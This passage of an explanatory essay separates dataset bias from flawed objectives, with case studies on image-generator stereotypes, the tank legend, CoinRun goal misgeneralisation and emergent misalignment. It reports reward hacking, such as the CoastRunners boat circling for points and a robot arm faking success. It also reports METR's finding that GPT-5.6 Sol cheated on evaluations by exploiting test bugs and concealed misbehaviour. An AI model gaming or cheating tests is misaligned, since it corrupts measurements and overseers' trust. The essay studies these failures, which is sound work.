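The 95% shows the direction of the effect but is not a forecast for any real generator, because the formula describes finished pictures and the sampler applies guidance to noisy ones. Raising probabilities to a power before adding noise gives a different result from raising them afterwards.

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) proves that guidance can make pictures less varied than its formula implies, even when the network's predictions are perfect. In its example, each "picture" is a single number, and the numbers have a variance of 1 with the prompt and 2 without it. At a guidance strength of 3, the formula gives a variance of 0.50. One standard sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, gives 0.39, and another, which adds none, gives 0.25. In a second example, the samplers also shifted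 the average.

For the sampler without fresh noise, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, worked out the missing factor. For strengths other than 0 and 1, the formula has to be multiplied by

exp(−½ w(w − 1) D),

where D adds up the squared differences between the guidance signals with and without the prompt, weighted by the noise level, along the path from noise to picture. Above a strength of 1, a picture becomes less likely than the formula implies if the two signals disagree strongly on the way to it. The correction depends on the whole path, so nobody can calculate it from the percentages in a table like the one above.

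### When captions explain the amplification

Researchers call it bias amplification when a generator's output is more skewed than its training data. Guidance is one possible cause, but the comparison between output and training data can also make bias look amplified when it isn't.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion, whose training pictures and captions were public. They used four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]", and generated 500 pictures for each combination of prompt and occupation. A classifier labelled the people in the training and generated pictures as male or female. For each occupation, they calculated

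amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. An occupation that goes from 25% women in training to 10% in the output scores 40 − 25, or 15 points.

The average was 12.57 points when they compared the output with all training pictures whose captions named the occupation. It fell as they made the captions and prompts more alike:

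| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions meeting both conditions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Gender words appeared in the captions of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones, so a prompt that just says "mechanic" more closely resembles the captions of male mechanics. Women appeared in 25% of all the training pictures of engineers, but in only about 10% of those whose captions had no gender words. They also appeared in 10% of the generated pictures of engineers.

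The same word could also mean different things in captions and prompts. "President" in a training caption could refer to the head of a company or a local business association, while the generator mostly drew heads of state.

The test made amplification difficult, so the low figure of 0.68 points is weak evidence that the explanation is almost complete. Almost 60% of the captions mentioned gender, and the generator followed those words 98% of the time, which left almost nothing to amplify. Amplification was 2.05 points for captions without gender words, but even those often described clothes or activities that hint at gender, so guidance had less room to change the result than with a short prompt. Some amplification also remained in the closest match between short prompts and captions, particularly for "A portrait photo of", at 8.72 points.

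Seshadri and colleagues show that much of the apparent amplification of bias comes from comparing short prompts with training captions that are worded differently. Someone who types "engineer" still gets about 10% women, partly because the short prompt matches an even more skewed part of the training data. Rewriting the training captions might correct this.

### Testing whether the data is the cause

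An investigator first has to establish that an odd result is common. Suppose a generator shows some trait in a fraction r of its pictures for a given prompt. The chance that all of n independent pictures show it is rⁿ. Setting rⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the lowest rate that the result supports at one-sided 95% confidence:

| Pictures generated, all with the trait | Lowest rate supported |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
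| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |

If the true rate were below 86%, getting 20 out of 20 would happen less than 5% of the time. A single picture is almost no evidence of the rate. The investigator should generate each picture from a new random starting point and leave out the one that raised the suspicion, because it was noticed for being odd.

#### The altered portrait

In 2023, an Asian student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked Playground AI, an image service, to turn her photograph into a professional LinkedIn portrait. It gave her a white face with blue eyes. The story spread widely, and *A discussion of discussions on AI bias* (Luu, 2024) examines the arguments that followed.

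The picture showed that the editor could change a person's apparent race, but not how often or why it did so. Many commenters objected that this was only one result, and the company's chief executive made the same point to the *Boston Globe*, asking whether rolling a 1 once shows that a die is biased. However, the student had asked for an edit of her own photograph, and an editor that changed a customer's apparent race even one time in twenty would have a serious fault.

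Anyone could use the service to repeat the test. Luu, who is of Vietnamese descent, used nearly the same prompt on a profile photograph taken in winter. None of the eight results shown looks East or Southeast Asian, and most look European. If those eight were all the results from the run, they would support a rate above 69% for outputs from that photograph that don't look East or Southeast Asian.

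The editor turned a darker summer photograph into four pictures, three that looked South Asian and one that looked Black, so the word "professional" was not simply making everyone white. The editor may have kept the approximate skin tone and redrawn the features, which would be a failure to preserve the face as well as a skew. Running the same photographs with a neutral request, such as a new background, would help to distinguish the two.

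Text-only prompts show the effect of the wording alone. Rob Ricci asked the service for LinkedIn pictures of professors in seven subjects, and only one or two people in the 28 pictures were not white. Luu tried six other professions, including doctor and banker, at a guidance strength of 7 and got roughly the same result. A request for a "trashy" picture of a porn star produced many more Asian faces.

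Luu's results show that a generator can draw too many Asian faces for one kind of prompt and too few for another. The two skews do not cancel out for the person using either prompt. Some commenters had argued that there could be no bias against Asian women because they are very common in the output of hobbyists' models, but being common in the output for some prompts does not rule out bias in others.

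#### Connecting the result to the training data

If a trait appears at a high rate across several prompts, the model has a consistent tendency to draw it, which may or may not come from the training pictures. If those pictures are public, an investigator can count how often the trait appears in the ones with captions worded like the prompt. The wording needs to be close because small changes can alter the output. For example, Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work".

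Other parts of the system can also produce a tendency:

- **Hidden prompt changes.** Some services rewrite a prompt before passing it to the generator. If possible, the investigator should switch this off or read the rewritten prompt.
- **Later tuning.** Developers often continue training a generator on selected pictures, so counts from the original collection may no longer apply. Comparing versions can help. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had longer training on a subset of higher-quality pictures than version 1.4, but its apparent amplification was almost the same, at 12.07 points.
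- **The sampler.** Repeating the test at a guidance strength of 1 shows how much of the skew comes from guidance. Changing the number of steps is also worth trying, although in *How I Met Your Bias* the skew had begun to appear even with so few steps that the pictures were still very noisy.

An outsider can usually vary the prompt given to a commercial generator and repeat the test, but cannot count the training pictures. Skewed training data may therefore be the most plausible explanation for an odd picture but remain unproven.

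### Faces edited to look "gay" or "straight"

This limit applies to *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), a study accepted for the 2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on 1,002 computer-generated faces. They asked each model to make every face look Hispanic, Black, White or Asian and either gay or straight, with one request for each of the eight combinations.

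Gemini and GPT both consistently refused to say whether a person in a photograph was gay. But Gemini carried out more than 99% of requests to edit faces and GPT more than 70%, producing 14,131 edited faces in total.

The researchers then trained classifiers to tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83% to 84% of the time for Gemini and 87% to 88% for GPT. As a control, they randomly split each kind of edit in half and trained classifiers to tell the halves apart. Accuracy was between 50% and 53%, so the high scores did not come from the method.

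The difference was also mostly in the faces. In pilot tests, the models sometimes added a partner or a rainbow flag, so the final prompt ruled out extra people and symbols. Accuracy was 85% when the pictures were cropped to the face. Expressions differed between the two kinds of edit, but accuracy was still 72% for GPT pictures with similarly open mouths.

#### Was make-up among the edits?

The researchers estimated how much each part of the face contributed to a classifier's answer. Skin accounted for almost half and hair for about a third, while the eyes and the mouth each accounted for less than 1%. In faces that looked female, hair accounted for almost half. The researchers do not report whether the models added or removed make-up.

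Eyeliner and lipstick are unlikely to be the main difference, because the figures for eyes and mouth are low. Other make-up could still be, since foundation and blusher would count as skin, and eye shadow might too. Skin and hair also cover most of a portrait, which tends to raise their totals. Labelling make-up in the original and edited faces would show directly whether it is the main difference.

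#### An incidental cue in the test

The researchers also asked for faces "with a criminal record" or without one. With the first version of the prompt, a classifier told GPT's two sets of edits apart with 97% accuracy. When the researchers looked at the pictures, they found that GPT had been adding police placards and mugshot backgrounds, so the classifier could have scored well without using the face.

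After they banned text, placards and mugshot framing, accuracy for GPT was 86%. The "gay" and "straight" edits from Qwen, whose weights are public, were as easy to separate as those from the other two models, but its "criminal" edits were nearly indistinguishable from the rest, at 54% to 61%.

#### Where the stereotypes come from

KhudaBukhsh writes in *AI models alter faces to give people stereotypical 'gay,' 'straight' or 'criminal'*, an article about the study, that the source of the stereotypes is not clear. Skewed photographs are an obvious candidate, but the stereotypes could also come from captions, text the models learned from, or later tuning. The study was not designed to distinguish between these sources.

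No edit can correctly make a face "look gay", so the request itself is part of the problem. A model that complies has to change something, and any consistent change lets a classifier separate the results. The 83% to 88% therefore shows that the models use consistent visual stereotypes. It does not show how gay and straight people differ, since none of the faces belonged to a real person, or measure how far the models exaggerate their training data.

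### Clocks stuck at ten past ten

Clocks make a cleaner test, because anyone can check whether the hands show the requested time. Watches in advertisements nearly always show 10:10, and generators tend to draw the same time. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports how often four models drew exactly 10:10 when the prompts asked for various times: 26.2% for Flux.1, 48.0% for the newer Flux.2, 33.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 47.0% for Gemini Nano Banana.

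In a larger test in October 2026, Cazzaniga asked 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks (*It's Always 10:10*, 2026). When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. The rate was slightly higher for the 20 current models (69%) than for the 32 older ones (62%).

Drawing 10:10 when nobody has asked for a time is a harmless default. Ignoring a request is a fault, so Cazzaniga also asked the current models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, in three ways:

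| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of each hand described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Same description, plus a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

Two models could not accept a drawing. Among the other 18, the success rate was 38% with digits alone and nearly double that with the drawing. Twelve of the models were also available on a second platform, where the pattern was similar.

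The averages hide large differences between models:

- **Fault gone.** GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from text alone. Seedream 5 Pro, Seedream 5 Flash and Nano Banana 2.1 came close.
- **Fault remains unless the user adds a drawing.** MAI Image 2.5 went from none of nine pictures correct with digits to all nine with the drawing. Flux.3 and Ideogram 4.5 went from none to seven.
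- **Fault remains even with a drawing.** Krea 2, Nano Banana Pro, Flux.2 Max and Flux.2 Pro still did poorly.

These groupings are based on only nine pictures per model for each kind of request on the main platform, but some defaults are strong enough to show in a small sample. On the second platform, Nano Banana Pro set all 54 clocks to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time. Clocks in the same picture are not independent, so it is safer to count pictures. All 18 pictures showed only 10:10, which supports a rate above about 85%.

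Two AI models read the clocks without access to the generator's name or the time requested in the prompt. AI models often misread clocks, but these two gave the same reading for 96% of the dials in the main test. A third model or Cazzaniga settled the rest.

The success with drawings shows that MAI Image 2.5 can draw hands at 2:35. It failed with digits because it had not learned to connect the written time with the position of the hands. That would be expected if most training pictures show 10:10 and few captions mention the time, since the model would then have few examples from which to learn the connection. However, Cazzaniga did not count training pictures and only presumes the link to advertising. The presumption is plausible because models from many developers show the same tendency.

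Generators are also known to have struggled to draw a wine glass filled to the brim, probably because photographs usually show glasses partly full. Cazzaniga mentions this problem but did not test it. The clock results don't show whether newer models have overcome it, because a model can learn to read times from a prompt without learning how a full glass looks.

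## Is the cause the data or the objective?

A learning system can fail because its training data were skewed, or because its designers chose an objective that rewards something they did not want. More representative data can fix the first problem but usually does not help with the second. The two are often hard to tell apart, and the best-known story about dataset bias has added to the confusion.

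### The tank legend

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, retold the story of the army's tank detector. In the story, researchers have 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a network on half of each set, and it classifies the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. The photographers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had passed its held-out test by distinguishing cloudy days from sunny ones.

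Yudkowsky used the story in several essays on AI as a global risk, although he said in 2008 that he had never found its source. Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, searched for it. Writers who cited a source always cited a recent one, often the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and those citations led no further back. Dreyfus published the story twice in 1992. Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that one version calls it a "legend" and the other, otherwise almost identical, omits the word.

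The details also vary far more than they would if people were retelling a real event. Depending on the version, the network learns clouds, shadows or differences in film development. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War. One person remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984.

A team at Philco-Ford ran a real project of this kind in 1962 and 1963, building a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper on it mentions no failure, and Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The group also noted in an earlier report that one step in preparing the pictures removed their absolute brightness.

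The tank story probably began with an audience member's question at a talk. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about 50 years earlier, on a network that detected tanks. Fredkin had stood up afterwards and objected that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. Branwen suggests that as people repeated the objection, they began to present it as a finding.

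That account is plausible but partly guesswork. Fredkin was recalling a single remark after half a century and did not name the speaker, so the link to Kanal and Randall is Branwen's inference. The absence of a published failure is also weaker evidence because of the secrecy, since a classified project could have failed without anyone reporting it. Still, nobody who tells the story has produced evidence that it happened.

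### Doing the wrong thing well

Branwen also thinks the story draws attention to the wrong danger. Dataset bias makes a system do its intended task badly because people collected the data carelessly. Branwen worries more about systems that competently pursue the wrong objective, which can happen even with perfect data.

This second failure is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. The system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. It is most familiar from reinforcement learning, in which a system called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely.

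In one of Branwen's examples, the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for triggering its bumper sensors, hoping it would learn to avoid furniture. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on its back. Practising in more rooms would not have helped.

Branwen says that badly chosen objectives are far more common than serious dataset bias. The essay lists more examples of reward hacking than of dataset bias, but these are collected anecdotes, which cannot show how often either problem occurs.

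#### The boat race

The classic case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players are meant to finish quickly but score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise that score. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

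DeepMind (2020) explains the loop as an effect of reward shaping, which means paying an agent for steps on the way to the goal. Such payments can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential is a number attached to each situation, such as the distance covered along the course. In the simplest version,

shaping reward = potential after the move − potential before it.

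A boat that returned to its starting point would then have lost as much reward as it gained, so a lap of the lagoon would add nothing to its total. But the targets in CoastRunners gave points again on every lap.

#### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

A more recent case concerns a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

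METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using methods that the task rules out. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
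| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so the highest figure probably reflects the cheating more than the model's ability. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

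### Four questions to ask of a failure

These differences suggest four questions for someone trying to find the cause of a failure:

- Would representative data remove it?
- Does better optimisation, such as longer training or a more capable model, shrink it or enlarge it?
- Does the output score well on the stated objective, even in the setting the designers had in mind?
- Does the system act to affect its own score?

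| | Mascara classifier | Boat-race agent | GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Would remove the cue | Would not help | Unknown |
| Better optimisation | Can enlarge it on the same pictures | Enlarges it | Unknown |
| Score in the intended setting | Poor | High | High only if cheating counts |
| Acts to affect its score | No | Yes, within the game | Yes, by getting round the test |

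Representative data would stop the classifier from relying on mascara, but might leave it with little to use. In the iris experiments, a classifier given only the clear part of the iris did barely better than guessing. A failure that remains after the data have improved may therefore mean that the task is too hard, not that the objective is at fault.

The question about optimisation separates the cases less well than Branwen suggests. According to Branwen, a better algorithm makes a wrong reward more dangerous because it optimises the wrong thing more effectively. A better algorithm can also worsen the effects of skewed data, and more optimisation helps with dataset bias only if the data improves too. In the earlier calculation, even the best possible classifier labelled every woman without mascara a man, and in the hair-colour experiments large networks did worse on their worst group than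 small ones.

The score is a more useful guide. On images where nobody wears mascara, the mascara rule is right half the time, so anyone with correct labels can see that something is wrong. But the boat scored extremely well on the course OpenAI wanted it to race, so someone had to watch it play to notice the problem.

The boat and GPT-5.6 Sol differ on the fourth question. The boat used the game's scoring as the programmers had built it, while GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited flaws in the test. The mascara classifier could do neither, because its answer doesn't change the picture or the correct label.

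Two cells in the last column are "unknown" because METR was testing the model, not training it. The model received no reward for high scores in those tests, so its tendency to cheat must have come from somewhere else. Earlier training may have rewarded similar behaviour, which would be a fault in the objective. The model may also have carried over a habit that was harmless on its training tasks, which would be closer to dataset bias. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

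### A correct objective with skewed data

Branwen's distinction leaves out a third possibility, in which the objective is correct but the data are skewed, and the system competently does the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this failure in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward.

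In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end. The coin corresponds to the iris, and the right-hand end to mascara.

The agent did reach some of the moved coins. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. It may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied simplicity bias) tested this with a counterfactual edit, making the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had mostly been running into coins by accident.

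The coin had always been beside the end wall, so the agent might have learned to look for the wall. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. It had learned to move right. However, the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest value just before the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different incidental cues.

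More varied data largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at seeking it. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough.

#### Goal misgeneralisation

Both teams call this failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. A correct objective does not prevent it, because every training level rewarded "go to the coin" and "go right" equally. Langosco and colleagues use the agent's score to distinguish it from a badly specified reward. Both problems produce unwanted behaviour, but an agent with a bad reward function scores well while the CoinRun agent scores badly.

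The definition in Shah and colleagues covers any learning system, not just agents. It has two main conditions:

- In the new setting, the system is capable of the intended task, meaning that a small amount of further tuning would get it to do the task well.
- Its behaviour there fits some other task instead.

The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Shah and colleagues therefore write that spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". They give the example of a skin-lesion classifier that responded to rulers, and describe its goal as detecting rulers.

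The mascara classifier probably does not meet the first condition. A large network trained on pictures without make-up did little better than chance at predicting gender from the iris region. If the classifier could not tell gender from iris texture, it relied on mascara because it lacked that ability, not because it had the wrong goal.

The network that confused hair colour with gender is a better candidate. A change to its training doubled its accuracy on blond men, so it could learn the task. But that change applied to all of training, and the definition requires quick tuning.

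Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. Under it, the same classifier can count as having the wrong goal or lacking the ability, depending on how much retraining the investigator allows.

### The case against a sharp line

Geirhos and colleagues use the concept of a shortcut for both problems. In their account, a reward function can contain shortcuts just as a dataset can, and reward hacking means exploiting one. This view makes mathematical sense because training a classifier means minimising its loss on a particular set of pictures, so the pictures are part of the objective. If they are skewed, training in effect optimises the wrong objective.

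The two problems are especially hard to separate when the objective comes from data. Branwen describes a simulated robot arm whose reward came from a second network, trained to predict how people would rate the arm's movements. The arm learned to stop between the camera and the target, so that it only appeared to have reached the target. This was reward hacking, but changing the data by showing raters the scene from more angles might have prevented it.

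OpenAI foresaw a similar problem with one of its proposed remedies for the boat race, which was to train a system on many games and have it infer a sensible reward for a new one. If leaving the road carried only a small penalty in the training games, the system might infer a small penalty even where the stakes were higher. The reward would then be wrong because of dataset bias.

In the essay, Branwen is also unsure how to classify a circuit designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Researchers wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and the algorithm produced one that picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory. It did what the researchers asked, but only near those computers. Branwen asks whether this was dataset bias, with the laboratory as the dataset.

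*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems, because designers can specify a goal badly and the system can then generalise badly from it. It also suggests that reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

Asking what would fix a failure is more practical than deciding what to call it. The CoinRun agent needed more varied levels, and the boat needed a different reward. Either kind of change could have improved the robot arm.

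### Narrow data and broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a failure in language models, called emergent misalignment, that doesn't quite match any of these cases. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on answers containing deliberately insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model's answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how common the problem was, because nobody had picked those questions to show the effect.

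*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on the same insecure code presented as teaching material, or when trained on secure code. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment.

A likely reason is that the original answers fitted two lessons equally well, writing insecure code and acting against the user. When the code is presented as part of a course, writing it helps the user, which rules out the second lesson. The researchers removed an ambiguity from the data, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

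Other results also point to the data:

- Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.
- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the ones most closely linked to the bad behaviour. They found stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on them did.

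The form of the data matters as well as its subject, because bad behaviour in a question-and-answer pair is the assistant's own, while in a story it is somebody else's.

However, more varied data does not always help. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased the misconduct. This is consistent with CoinRun. Moving the coin around breaks the link between the coin and the end of the level, but giving bad advice on several subjects reinforces what the examples have in common, which is that the advice is bad.

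In these experiments, the researchers trained the model to imitate answers about code. Malicious answers on other subjects did nothing to improve its score, so emergent misalignment here is not reward hacking. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, which shows that it does not depend on imitation.

### What still separates an agent from a classifier

The usual answer is that an agent stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal. For example, Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random agent, even though it could observe its penalties.

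But a classifier can also do worse than random guessing. The Coloured-MNIST network described earlier did so when the researchers reversed the usual link between colour and label, so being consistently wrong is not unique to agents.

A clearer difference is that an agent's actions affect what it encounters next. A classifier's mistake on one picture doesn't change which picture it gets next, but an agent can use its skills to get into worse and worse situations. Langosco and colleagues give this as a reason why goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than incompetence. The difference comes from how the system is used, so it disappears if someone connects a classifier to a machine that acts on its answers.

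Some agents plan by using one model to predict the results of their actions and another to judge how good those results are. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the judging model is biased, better predictions can make the agent's behaviour worse, because the agent then plans more competently for the wrong goal.

The strongest difference, covered by the fourth question, is that only a system that can act on its surroundings can interfere with how people measure it. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour as well as to cheat. A classifier that relies on mascara can mislead its developers for years, but it cannot hide the cue from them, so testing it on women without mascara will reveal the problem.

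### Does dataset bias correct itself?

Branwen argues that dataset bias tends to limit itself, particularly in systems that keep learning. A biased system makes errors, and each error is a new example that contradicts the bias. Reward hacking isn't limited this way, because the reward function doesn't count a boat circling a lagoon as an error.

The argument requires someone to notice the errors, label them correctly and use them for training. The earlier example shows how much depends on the labels. Its training set has 500 men, 300 women with mascara and 200 women without it. The developers then use the classifier in a place where nobody wears mascara, and it labels all of the next 1,000 people as men, although half are women. The table shows what happens if the developers add these cases to the training set.

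| Labels for the new cases | Men and women without mascara in the training set | Accuracy the iris cue needs to change a decision |
|---|---|---|
| No new cases added | 500 and 200 | 71% |
| Correct labels for everyone | 1,000 and 700 | 59% |
| Correct labels for half, the rest left out | 750 and 450 | 63% |
| The classifier's own answers | 1,500 and 200 | 88% |

In the example, the iris cue is right 60% of the time. With correct labels for everyone, the cue barely passes the bar after one round, and accuracy in the new place can rise from 50% to 60%. With labels for only half the people, the cue doesn't pass yet. If the developers use the classifier's own answers as labels, its errors strengthen the bias that caused them.

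In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied what happens when a model's outputs become training data for later models. They found that bias could grow from one round to the next, in image classification as well as in other tasks. How much it grew depended closely on whether the model's outputs resembled samples from the training data.

In the mascara example, two in seven of the people without mascara in the original training set are women. A classifier that always picks the more likely label would label none of the new people without mascara as women. A classifier that answered "woman" for a random two in seven of them would keep the proportion the same, so the bias would persist without growing.

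Errors can also go unnoticed. Research groups had been predicting gender from irises for ten years before Kuehlkamp and colleagues published the evidence about mascara. The test pictures had the same skew as the training pictures, so the classifiers' mistakes looked like the ordinary errors of a fairly accurate system. If these had been products in daily use rather than research projects, complaints might have exposed the problem sooner.

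Some evidence also supports Branwen's side. The CoinRun agent needed random coins in only 2% of its levels, and the misaligned language models needed only a few hundred good examples, so a small number of counterexamples can evidently have a large effect. In both cases, though, researchers already knew what was wrong and chose the examples to correct it.

#### An agent that learns from its own mistakes

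The fairest test of the claim is a system that never stops learning and gets an automatic signal when it does badly. Shah and colleagues built one, a small grid on which an agent earns a point for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. With n trees left, out of a maximum of 10, the chance of a new tree at each step is

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11),

but never less than one in a million. With one tree left, the chance is about 9%. With none left, it falls to one in a million, so the agent does best in the long run by leaving some trees standing.

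At first the agent chopped too slowly to do any damage, and it earned more reward as it got better at chopping. Its experience so far was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". Once it was good enough to clear almost every grid, its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and the reward recovered.

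The bias corrected itself, as Branwen predicts, but only after the agent had destroyed nearly all the trees. When the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and it never recovered.

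## Does the cue matter where the model is used?

A classifier can rely on an incidental cue without doing harm, as when grass helps it recognise cows in hikers' photographs. This reliance does harm if the cue's link to the label is different where people use the model, if the errors fall mainly on one group, or if someone sells the model as measuring something it does not.

The rule "mascara means woman" can do all of these. If half the people are women, and a share m of the women and n of the men wear mascara, then

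accuracy = (1 + m − n) / 2.

| Women with mascara | Men with mascara | Accuracy | Women misclassified | Men misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 0% |

If half the men start wearing mascara, accuracy falls from 80% to 55%, even though the rule and the women haven't changed. A held-out test could not have revealed this drop, because no man in the collection wore mascara.

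Even at 80% accuracy, the rule misclassifies only women. A shop that used it to count customers would find only 30 of every 50 women, but could correct the total once it knew this. Correcting the total would not help a woman who was denied a service because of the rule.

A company that claimed the rule reads iris texture would mislead its buyers even if the rule stayed just as accurate. For example, a buyer might combine it with a second classifier that looks at the whole face, and treat agreement between the two as strong evidence when both had detected the same mascara.

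The same arithmetic works for any model. Its expected accuracy in a new place is the average of its accuracy on each group, weighted by that group's share of the cases there. This assumes that the model does as well on each group there as it did in testing.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured what happens when a link changes, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained models on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept Indiana's for an external test. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

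A network trained on patients from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. It did no worse in Indiana than at either training hospital alone, where it scored 0.733 (NIH) and 0.805 (Mount Sinai). The combined figure is therefore misleading, and the drop from it is not evidence of a loss of skill.

The combined score was higher because the hospital predicted the label. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861.

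A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Part of the signal came from a metal token that technicians place in the frame to mark the patient's left or right side. Hiding the tokens would not have removed the signal, because when the researchers divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions on average.

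To test whether a pneumonia detector would use this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
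| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

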